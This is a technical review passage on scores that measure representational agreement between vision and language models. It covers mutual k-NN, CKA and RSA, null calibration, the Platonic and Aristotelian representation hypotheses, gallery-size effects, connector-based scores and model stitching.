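The best-known claim based on these scores is that language models align more closely with vision models as they improve. Huh and colleagues reported this in 2024 after comparing all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models, using mutual k-NN with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, and better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP's image encoder scored higher than encoders trained without captions. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1.

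Anyone choosing an encoder by its alignment score needs to know whether a difference in score between two models comes from how they represent images or from their size and the choice of test data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues took the trend as evidence that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and large networks recover the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

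They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Each event in it produces exactly one image and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event. Some training methods teach a network which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under mild conditions, the dot product of two of its vectors then approaches, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Because images and captions correspond one to one with events, these probabilities are the same for two images as for their two captions. The image network and the text network therefore end up with the same similarity table.

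Real captions do not meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues note that words cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that no photograph can fully convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases, they expect the information shared by image and text to limit how far agreement can rise.

### Agreement between unrelated vectors

A score can be well above zero even when there is no relationship. In the four-photograph example from the previous section, the true pairing gave a CKA of 0.82, a mutual k-NN of 0.50 and an RSA of 0.66. Averaged over all 24 possible orders of the captions, CKA is 0.57, mutual k-NN is 0.33 and RSA is 0. So more than two thirds of the CKA score does not depend on which caption goes with which photograph.

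Gröger and colleagues worked out how this chance level depends on the width of the vectors. Suppose the image vectors and caption vectors are independent random numbers with variance 1. The numerator of CKA is a sum of d_x × d_y squared covariances, one for each pair of features, where d_x and d_y are the two widths. Each averages 1/(n−1), so the expected total is

d_x d_y / (n−1)

For two spaces of equal width d, compared on n items, the chance level of normalised CKA is approximately d/(n + d), which is roughly proportional to d/n while d is small compared with n. With 1,024 items, it is 0.09 for vectors of 100 numbers, 0.43 for 768 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of the same family but different widths on the same 1,024 images and found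 that the correction for chance grew with the combined width (r = 0.88).

Width also inflates the score when there is genuine agreement. Very wide random vectors for different items are almost at right angles to each other, so both similarity tables have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which makes them look alike. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for two random spaces with some shared signal and a fixed number of items, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the signal.

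Mutual k-NN doesn't have this problem. If the two neighbour lists are unrelated, each item on one list has a k/(n−1) chance of being on the other. That is 0.33 for the four photographs with k = 1 and 0.0098 for 1,024 items with k = 10, regardless of the models' widths. RSA leaves out the diagonal and is a correlation, so its chance level stays near zero.

### Reporting the best pair of layers

Huh and colleagues reported only the best score over all pairs of layers. A model pair with 12 image layers and 32 text layers has 384 scores, and one with 40 and 80 has 3,200. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed their average, and by more when there are more scores, so deeper models have an advantage even if no image layer has anything in common with any text layer.

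Gröger and colleagues give a bound on the size of this effect:

expected best score ≤ μ + C σ √(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread, M is the number of layer pairs and C is a constant. Because of the square root and the logarithm, the second term grows slowly, by about 16% when M goes from 384 to 3,200. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the effective number of separate attempts is smaller than M. Still, the effect of depth adds to that of width, because deeper models are usually wider too. In a simulation with random vectors, the best CKA was clearly higher for models of 128 layers than for models of 2 layers.

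### Null calibration, step by step

Both effects can be measured by shuffling, since a random order of captions destroys any real relationship but keeps the widths, the depths and the number of items. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general correction, null calibration:

1. Compute the score on the true pairing, exactly as it will appear in the report. If that is the best of all layer pairs, take the best.
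2. Shuffle the captions and repeat the whole calculation, using the same shuffled order for every layer. Do this K times, with K between 200 and 500.
3. Sort the true score together with the K shuffled scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the entry at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 500 shuffles, that is the 476th of 501.
4. Rescale the true score s, setting negative results to zero:

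s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1. Shuffling each layer pair separately and then taking the best calibrated value still favours deep models, because they have more pairs to choose from.

The method also gives a p-value, the share of the K + 1 scores that are at least as high as the true one. The four photographs fail this test because two wrong orders of the captions give a slightly higher CKA (0.826 and 0.824) than the true order (0.818). One swaps the cat with the dog and the red car with the taxi. The other is the wrong matching that tied with the true one under the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Three of the 24 orders therefore score at least 0.818, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The calibrated CKA is zero.

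Shuffling takes little compute for most scores because each network's similarity table is computed only once. With 200 shuffles, Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mutual k-NN on a single graphics card. With many model pairs, some will pass the threshold by chance (about ten in 204 at the 5% level), so Gröger and colleagues add a standard correction for multiple tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration with 500 shuffles, also on 204 model pairs.

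### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment and measured the Pearson correlation between each score and the language models' skill ranking, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with language-model ranking, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (diagonal removed) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
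| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Calibration removed much of the growth in CKA with model quality, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance under both CKA and mutual k-NN. "No trend" describes unbiased CKA well but is a little strong for linear CKA, which still had a correlation of 0.45.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. As further evidence, they used a version of CKA that depends on distances but counts only very close items. After calibration, it showed no agreement for most model pairs. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since identical distances give identical neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

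Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain why neighbourhoods might match when distances don't. In their model, every item has a few attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. A network's vector for the item is a weighted sum of attribute vectors plus noise. Two items that share many attributes are close in every strong network, so neighbour lists match. But each network weights the attributes differently, so the exact similarities differ.

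They also dispute the explanation of the width effect. A wider space has room for more attribute vectors at nearly right angles to each other, which reduces interference between attributes. On this account, wider models agree more partly because they represent the attributes more cleanly. Across 30 models, the extracted attribute vectors were closer to right angles in wider spaces, but the raw representations were not. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different results under calibration. A genuine gain from width would disappear when the captions are shuffled, so it would raise the true score above the shuffled scores and remain after calibration. In the Wikipedia experiment, calibration removed most of the rise in CKA.

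### A larger gallery and closer neighbours

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) changed the test set, which calibration leaves as it is. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection they searched for each query's neighbours. One gallery held a million Wikipedia pairs and another held 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which would have produced trivial matches between neighbours. The caption "coat of arms" alone occurred 2,716 times in the Wikipedia data.

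Mutual k-NN between the vision encoder DINOv2-base and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell at k = 10 from 0.135 in the small gallery to 0.008 in the largest, and at k = 1 from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance agreement also fell, to less than one in a million at k = 10, so 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at any gallery size.

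Scores were much more stable for pairs of models of the same kind. At every gallery size tested, OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B had a k = 1 score of 0.59 to 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 had a score of 0.35 to 0.45. A larger gallery therefore does not by itself explain the fall in mutual k-NN for the other pairs.

With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a car photograph may be the only other vehicles available, so both models pick them. With millions of items, DINOv2 can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are good matches. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the gallery size, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew. They also found that the advantage of stronger language models disappeared in the million-item gallery at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the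 gallery.

They tested other explanations by choosing the best layers again at each gallery size, using larger models, and replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. The scores still fell as the gallery grew, although they were higher with the longer descriptions. The same pattern appeared with video and audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

The comparison with same-kind pairs is limited because two language models read identical text, whereas an image and its caption contain different information. The caption "a red car at the kerb", for example, leaves out which way the car is facing. Some of the fall may therefore reflect what captions omit rather than how the language model organises what they contain.

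### Does "local" agreement mean fine agreement?

Gröger and colleagues concluded that local agreement is real and global agreement is mostly an artefact of model size. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are too broad a group to count as local, because the nearest 1% of a varied collection are roughly items of the same kind. On this view, neighbour agreement, which survived calibration, and global agreement, which weakened, both measure the same coarse overlap.

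The dispute is largely about the meaning of "local". Gröger and colleagues use it to distinguish the order of neighbours from the distances to them, within a fixed set of items. Koepke and colleagues use it to refer to how fine a distinction the neighbours represent, which depends on how densely the items cover the world. Both sets of results can be right. At 1,024 items, stronger language models share more neighbours with vision models, but this gives no evidence that the two kinds of model share fine distinctions. But Koepke and colleagues' objection doesn't explain why calibration affected the trends in mutual k-NN and CKA differently. If the two metrics measured the same overlap, calibration should have affected their trends similarly.

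Koepke and colleagues looked for the boundary between coarse and fine on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using 500-word machine-written captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions, but 51% to 58% when measured with RSA.

They then rebuilt each representation from only its largest directions of variation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Between two vision models or two language models, it fell by at most 0.02. Adding the smaller directions kept bringing each model's item ordering closer to its own full ordering, so those directions were not just noise. So vision and language models share a few broad contrasts but arrange the remaining detail differently.

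In their results, RSA computed only among images of the same class reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, a higher share than for the whole set. That fits this account less well, because if all the disagreement lay in fine distinctions within a class, that share should have been the lowest.

### What the captions contribute

Mutual k-NN assumes that images and captions match one to one. Before removing duplicates, Koepke and colleagues found that 24.6% of images in the Wikipedia collection had more than one caption and 7.1% of captions had more than one image. To test how this affects the scores, they used a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption. As they added images, mutual k-NN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Adding captions for each image had the same effect.

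This happens because, if ten pictures illustrate one caption, the nearest neighbours of each picture are the other nine. The caption appears only once in the text data, so its neighbours must be captions of other pictures, and the two lists of neighbours differ even if the two models organise the content in the same way. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this result as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence against agreement between the models.

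Agreement also depends on the content of the captions. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raise it, and Koepke and colleagues later found that the gain levels off between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that the original Wikipedia captions lower agreement even between two language models. On those captions, one pair of language models from different families had an RSA of 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 among language models reading machine-written captions of the same images. The 2024 experiment used the Wikipedia captions, so its measurements were noisy.

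Noise from caption wording affects some language models more than others. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) estimates how reliably a single caption determines a model's representation of the scene, and finds that this reliability varies about threefold across language models. A language model can therefore score higher because it is less sensitive to wording, without representing the scene more like a vision model does. Averaging a model's vectors over several captions of the same image raised mutual k-NN, but a gap remained even after the study corrected for the noise.

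Scores may also depend on how familiar the test items are. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found more agreement on frequent words than on rare ones. This evidence comes only from text, but it suggests that a test set of everyday objects will give higher scores than one of unusual objects.

### Do newer language models continue the trend?

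Koepke and colleagues extended the 2024 experiment to 55 language models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to agreement with DINOv2 for 19 models from the original study, then checked how well the line predicted 36 newer ones. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the line does worse than guessing the newer models' average.

The trend partly continued for predicting Wikipedia text (R² = 0.49) and for the sentence-ending test HellaSwag (R² = 0.30). R² was negative for science questions (ARC, −0.58), general knowledge (MMLU, −0.66), logic (LogiQA2, −1.41) and school mathematics (GSM8K, −1.75). On these four tests, newer models were more capable but did not agree more with DINOv2. R² was also negative for newer models without instruction training, so instruction training was not the cause. With calibrated CKA and RSA, R² was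 negative on all six tests.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend depends on the captions. They correlated the MMLU accuracy of 21 language models with agreement with DINOv3, using 1,024 items and k = 10 on each dataset:

| Captions | Pearson r with MMLU accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
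| WIT, the Wikipedia captions | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 |

After calibration, the DOCCI correlation was 0.66. Shortened captions did almost as well, so length cannot be the main reason for the difference. Herbst and colleagues attribute it to clean captions that describe what is visible. On DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 for ARC but not significant for GSM8K. They suggest that factual knowledge overlaps with what images show and arithmetic doesn't. Agreement with a vision model is therefore not a general measure of a language model's ability.

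These results do not fully contradict those of Koepke and colleagues, because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation over older and newer models together, including BLOOMZ, one of the weaker families in the 2024 study. This correlation can be high even if agreement has stopped rising among the strongest models. Koepke and colleagues tested for that plateau directly, but on the noisy Wikipedia captions. Fitting a line to the older models on DOCCI and checking whether the newer ones follow it would address both problems.

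### Which layers agree, and how high is high?

Herbst and colleagues also mapped the score for every pair of layers instead of reporting only the best. For DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia data, agreement appeared mainly in the later layers and peaked at 0.143 for layer 21 of the encoder and layer 30 of the language model. The last layers never gave the highest score, and their scores were sometimes far below it. A low score computed on an encoder's final output may therefore only mean that an earlier layer matches better.

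Keeping only about 100 main directions of variation in each representation was enough to preserve most of the neighbour agreement, although the language models have 1,536 to 5,120 directions. In the ImageNet experiment, three directions were enough to reach the peak RSA, so agreement on neighbours seems to draw on more of the representation than agreement on the broad layout does.

Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was a strong score with some noise or a weak one. To address this, Herbst and colleagues scored other kinds of model pairs on the same data, including the paired encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model for matching images with text.

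| Models compared | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, image and text encoders | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP, image and text encoders | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, images and text | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

DINOv2 or DINOv3, paired with language models adapted to produce text embeddings, scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI. That is higher than the scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2, although the DINO models and the language models had never been trained together. Pairs of models of the same kind scored around 0.5.

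By this standard, 0.16 on the Wikipedia data is not negligible, as it lies between the scores of SigLIP 2 and CLIP. However, a pair of models that scores above CLIP would not necessarily match images to captions better than CLIP does. CLIP is trained to place an image near its own caption, whereas mutual k-NN compares an image's neighbours among images with its caption's neighbours among captions. A pair of encoders can be good at matching images to captions and still have only a moderate mutual k-NN score.

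### What a report of a score must state

A reader can interpret a score only if its author gives:

- the two networks, the layers, the pooling method and any clipping or centring of the vectors, and whether the layers are the best of a search;
- the number of items n together with the neighbourhood size k, since k = 10 means the nearest 1% of 1,000 items and the nearest 0.001% of a million;
- the source and typical length of the captions, the number of captions per image and the treatment of duplicates;
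- the raw score, the calibrated score and the number of shuffles. If several items belong together, such as five captions of one image, the shuffling must respect those groups, because the calibration of Gröger and colleagues assumes that items are interchangeable;
- scores on the same items for two vision models, two language models and a model trained to match images with text.

In the study by Herbst and colleagues, DINOv3 ViT-L (layer 21, class token) and Qwen3-8B (layer 30, mean pooling) have a mutual k-NN of 0.143, the highest score over all layer pairs. The test data are 1,024 Wikipedia images with one short caption each, and k is 10. Chance for a single layer pair is 0.010. On the same items, CLIP's two encoders score 0.199, and two vision models compared with each other score up to 0.538.

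## Scores that use a trained connector

In a vision-language model, the connector transforms the encoder's vectors before the language model processes them. Two spaces with a low mutual k-NN or CKA may therefore still work together if there is a suitable map between them. Several scores train such a map and measure how well it works. A good score can come from the two pretrained models, but also from the map, its training data or an easy test.

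### Captions from two frozen models

Model stitching joins the front of one trained network to the back of another through a small trained layer. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) stitched image encoders to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They froze both networks and trained a single matrix between them for 15,000 steps on captioned web images from CC3M. GPT-J could then describe photographs and answer questions about them. Training the encoder or extra language-model parameters as well helped little and often made the results worse.

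The three main encoders differed in how much language their training used. CLIP was trained on full captions, a ResNet classifier on category labels, and BEiT on images alone, by predicting hidden parts of a picture. All three were equally good at passing on properties such as whether an animal was large or small, but BEiT was worse at passing on the exact category, such as hippo or elephant. Merullo and colleagues concluded that language models and vision models organise concepts in similar ways, and that language in the encoder's training increases the similarity.

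They also noted that captions can make the map look better than it is. If the image vectors convey only "beach", GPT-J may add a sandcastle because text about beaches often mentions them, and the photograph may happen to contain one. As controls, they tested encoders with random weights and a "blind" model in question answering. They did not equalise the number of vectors per image, which was 196 for BEiT, 144 for CLIP and 2 for the classifier.

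### The A score and connector training loss

The A score of Yang and colleagues turns this set-up into a number. For an image I with a caption of T tokens y₁ to y_T,

A = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | f(I), earlier caption tokens)

where f(I) stands for the image tokens that the connector produces. A is at most 0, and higher is better.

Suppose the caption is "a red car" and the language model, given the photograph, assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.92, and their mean, A, is −1.07. Without the photograph, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1, with a mean logarithm of −2.00. If the caption continues with "on the road", and these words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 with or without the photograph, A rises from −1.07 to −0.71. Predictable wording therefore raises A even when the photograph does not help the model predict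 it.

Yang and colleagues used LLaVA-558K, a set of 558,000 image-caption pairs, to train a two-layer connector from each encoder to a frozen Vicuna-7B. They then averaged A over 100 random images, which gave −1.81 for a SigLIP 2 encoder and −1.97 for a CLIP encoder. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token was about 16% with SigLIP 2 and 14% with CLIP.

Every encoder was scored with the same captions and language model, so the bonus for predictable wording was about the same for each and should not affect their order. The bonus does vary between language models and caption sets, so A values from different ones are not comparable. A connector can also raise A without conveying anything about the image. Its output works like a prompt, so it can include a component, identical for every image, that makes the language model write in the style of the training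 captions. Scoring each caption with the wrong image would show how much of A comes from style.

The 100 test images came from the same dataset as the connector's training images, so the connector had probably trained on them and could score well by memorising its training pairs. The dataset also contains few images of text, numbers or symbols, so A is a poor measure of document reading.

Yang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that if the vector for an image of a concept is close to the vector for its word, then fine-tuning on images is nearly equivalent to fine-tuning on text. A doesn't measure that closeness, since connector training doesn't require it.

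Connector training loss is A with the sign reversed, apart from the choice of captions. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) gives the usual formula, which averages −log P over the tokens of each caption and then over the captions in a batch. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the final loss of connector training as a score. It tracked the quality of finished models less well than the AC score or alignment probing, both described below.

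One advantage of the loss over A is that memorisation cannot lower it much if the connector passes through the data only once, because each batch then contains captions the connector has not yet trained on. But the loss depends on the length of training. Yang, Tang and colleagues gave the loss the same computing budget as the other scores, and after a short run a low loss may mean only that the connector learned quickly.

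### The C score and the AC score

Yang and colleagues' C score measures correspondence, the matching of the same point across two images. Their test data, SPair-71k, consists of image pairs on which people have marked matching points. For each marked point in the first image, the experimenter takes the encoder's vector there and finds the location in the second image with the most similar vector. With m marked points,

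C = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ |pᵢ(predicted) − pᵢ(true)| < threshold ]

The bracket equals 1 if the predicted location is within a threshold distance of the true one and 0 otherwise. The threshold grows with the size of the object. The SigLIP 2 encoder above scored 16.75 and the CLIP encoder 15.66, so each placed about one point in six correctly.

C requires no training and no language model, so it stays the same whichever language model the developer intends to use. Because it is computed on natural photographs from SPair-71k, it gives little indication of whether an encoder can tell one printed letter from another. Yang and colleagues cite this, and the lack of text in the data for A, to explain why SigLIP 2 beat CLIP on both scores but did worse on MME, which has many questions about text in images.

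The AC score combines the two in a quadratic formula:

AC = w₀ + w₁A + w₂C + w₃A² + w₄AC + w₅C²

The squared terms and w₄AC, which contains the product of A and C, allow for a trade-off, since encoders with a high A often have a low C. The six weights are fitted separately for each benchmark, using the results of fully trained models. An encoder therefore has one A and one C but a different AC score for every benchmark, and computing that score requires training some complete models first.

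A quadratic in two variables has six free weights, so it can fit a good deal of noise. With 15 encoders and two random variables, it explains 5/14 of the variance on average, or 36%. When Yang and colleagues put random scores into the fit, they got 37%, compared with 94% for the real A and C. The margin is clear, but the 94% was measured on the same models used for the fit. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues propose training only about four complete models and predicting the rest. Four results cannot determine six weights, so infinitely many quadratics fit them perfectly, and the predictions depend on which one the fitting method picks by default.

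### Alignment probing

Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024), in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, trained a connector to match images with captions instead of generating captions. They froze an image encoder and a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and trained one linear layer on top of each. The two layers map images and captions into a shared space of 2,048 dimensions. Training raises the similarity of an image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption in the batch. Each batch has 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion image-caption combinations.

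Training used 2.2 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, with detailed machine-written captions added to the originals, and ran for 100 passes over the data. The test used COCO, a separate set of captioned everyday photographs. Its measure, R@10, is the share of searches in which the correct match is among the ten most similar items, averaged over image-to-caption and caption-to-image searches. Because the training and test data differ, memorising training pairs cannot directly raise the score.

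Most encoders reached an R@10 of 50% to 75% with the same text model. DINOv2 did best among the encoders trained without text, while MAE encoders, which learn to reconstruct missing pixels, did much worse. Across encoders, the score had a correlation of 0.991 with ImageNet accuracy when a classifier labelled each image by its nearest neighbours, and 0.847 when the classifier was linear. MAE was an outlier in the linear case because it classified well but aligned poorly. Zhang and colleagues infer that alignment depends more on clustering, the tendency of images of the same thing to lie close together, than on whether a straight boundary can separate the classes.

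The correlation of 0.991 could also mean that the probe mostly measures the general quality of the encoder, since a test without any text orders the encoders almost identically. Similarly, with DINOv2 fixed, the scores of different text models had a correlation of 0.994 with their results on MTEB, a benchmark of language tasks. Because each comparison kept one side fixed, it could not distinguish a good encoder from one that suits a particular language model.

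Zhang and colleagues chose linear layers because a more flexible map could create alignment that the frozen models do not have. In their later experiments, which kept DINOv2-L and one text model frozen throughout, a linear layer ranked the correct caption first for 13.5% of COCO images. A wide nonlinear layer raised this to 22.5%, changes to the loss function to 36.7%, and adding detailed captions to 45.4%. A probing score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which connector was used and how it was trained.

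The probe also has to convey less information than a connector. It compresses the image into one vector, which only needs to distinguish that image from others in the test set. An encoder could score well on this and still lack the local detail that a language model needs to read a sign or count objects.

### Predicting caption vectors from image vectors

A cheaper method skips the language model's output and predicts its vectors directly. Let the rows of X be the image vectors and the rows of Y the caption vectors. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

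‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The experimenter fits W on some of the pairs and computes the score on the rest:

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is a true caption vector, ŷᵢ is the map's prediction of it, and ȳ is the average caption vector. Yang, Tang and colleagues fit the map on half of their pairs and test it on the other half.

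The held-out half is essential because the map, like CCA, can fit even shuffled captions when there are fewer training pairs than numbers in each image vector.

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used the same regression but scored it with Pearson's r between predicted and true values, averaged over all the numbers in the vector. They took 1,000 COCO images and fitted the map five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the data. Pearson's r and R² can differ. If the true values are −2, 0 and 2 and the predictions are −1, 0 and 1, then r is 1 but R² is 0.75. The penalty λ tends to shrink predictions in this way, so r is usually higher.

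The method gives separate scores for predicting image features from caption features and for the reverse. He et al. found that even early language-model layers could predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. Turning the photographs grey had no significant effect on either score, while removing everything but the background lowered both. Scrambling the word order of the captions caused a large drop only in the score for predicting captions from images.

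He and colleagues take these results as evidence that meaning, not surface form, drives the agreement. The photograph results support this, but the scrambling result is harder to interpret. A language model's vector for a scrambled sentence partly reflects the scrambled word order, which can't be predicted from an image, so the score can fall because the target has become noisier.

Averaging the vectors of several captions of one image raised the score, up to about ten captions. When He and colleagues shuffled which captions went with which images, averaging no longer helped, so the gain depended on captions that matched the image. The match could still be coarse. If caption vectors vary mainly between indoor and outdoor scenes, a map that captures only this difference can have a high R².

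### What successful stitching does not prove

All these scores assume that a simple map can succeed only if the two models already represent similar things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this assumption with image classifiers and counterexamples. As is usual, they counted two networks as compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

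In one test, the sender had learned to classify plain coloured squares, and the receiver recognised handwritten digits in greyscale with 99% accuracy. The stitch was trained and tested only on the squares, and accuracy was 100% at every layer. In another test, a network trained on ten ImageNet classes passed its representations to a network trained to recognise ten birds by their song. Stitched just before the last layer, the combined network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own task.

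In the most extreme case, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender network with a random vector for each class and produced examples by adding noise to it. Stitched into an ImageNet classifier with 76.1% accuracy, these vectors reached 96.6% from the third block of layers onwards and 100% from the fourth.

Simple algebra explains why this can work. Take ten clusters with average vectors m₁ to m₁₀. If the vectors have many more than ten entries, random averages are almost certainly linearly independent, and for any ten targets t₁ to t₁₀ there is a matrix W with

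W m_c = t_c for every class c

The stitch can map each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to some class, whatever the cluster contains. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely so that the clusters overlapped, and they suggest that stitching works largely because of clustering, not shared information. This fits the close link between alignment probing and nearest-neighbour accuracy.

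Merullo and colleagues' captioning result is stronger evidence than a stitched classifier, because captioning is harder than sorting images into ten classes. A caption combines many words, and new images combine familiar things in new ways. But a connector can still learn separate entries, such as "this cluster means dog", without using any structure common to both models. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares such a connector to a lookup table. A better test is whether the map works for concepts outside its training data, as a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors does for words it was not trained on. In the paper's version of this test, a LLaVA model named held-out concepts in 21.5% of images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data.

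Failure is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that there may be no good linear map, or training may not have found one.

The score also depends on the connector's training objective. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares objectives that match only the final output, as caption training does, with one that matches the receiver's vectors at the joint. Matching only the output can be too lenient, because the connector may exploit quirks of the receiver to get the right answer. Matching at the joint can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiver's internal vectors from the joint up to the layer before the output.

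*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on the error after stitching that depends on how similar the two models' tables of pairwise similarities are, which connects stitching to the scores that need no training. It also proposes the control that Merullo and colleagues ran, stitching from a network with random weights, to measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

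### What the connector changes

A connector may discard or rearrange visual information even if it supports good captions. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares image vectors before and after the connectors of three finished models. Its first measure is the mutual k-NN formula, applied to the same images in the encoder's output space and the connector's output space.

On three sets of images for question answering, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of each image's nearest neighbours after the connector. LLaVA kept at most 61.6%, at k = 100, and Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%. To test whether the new neighbours were worse, Li, Tang and colleagues took photographs of 200 bird species and checked whether each photograph's five nearest neighbours included one of the same species.

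| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors × width before the connector | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 1,152 | 576 × 1,280 |
| Vectors × width after the connector | 576 × 4,096 | 64 × 4,096 | 144 × 3,584 |
| Neighbours kept, bird photographs | 40% | 39% | 8% |
| Same species among the nearest five, before | 21.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% |
| Same species among the nearest five, after | 17.2% | 25.3% | 26.4% |
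| Reconstruction error, COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |

The connectors of LLaVA and Idefics2 made the search worse. LLaVA's relative loss is 21% by these figures, although the paper's text gives 41.4%. Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the neighbours most, yet it more than doubled the success rate. Li, Tang and colleagues suspect this is because its developers kept training the encoder with the rest of the model. Low overlap therefore shows that the connector has reorganised the space, but not that it has damaged it. It also makes scores taken before the encoder and language model are joined less informative, since the language model may never receive the neighbourhoods they describe.

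The second measure tests whether the original vectors can be recovered from the connector's output. For each model, Li, Tang and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors, using COCO images. LLaVA's reconstruction error was small even though its connector had replaced about half of the neighbours, so the connector had rearranged the information but kept most of it.

Comparing reconstruction errors across the three models is less reliable. The connectors of Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL shorten the sequence, so their reconstruction networks had to be transformers, whereas LLaVA's was a simple three-layer network. When Li, Tang and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237 even though the connector had not changed. They acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish information the connector destroyed from information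 the reconstruction network failed to recover.

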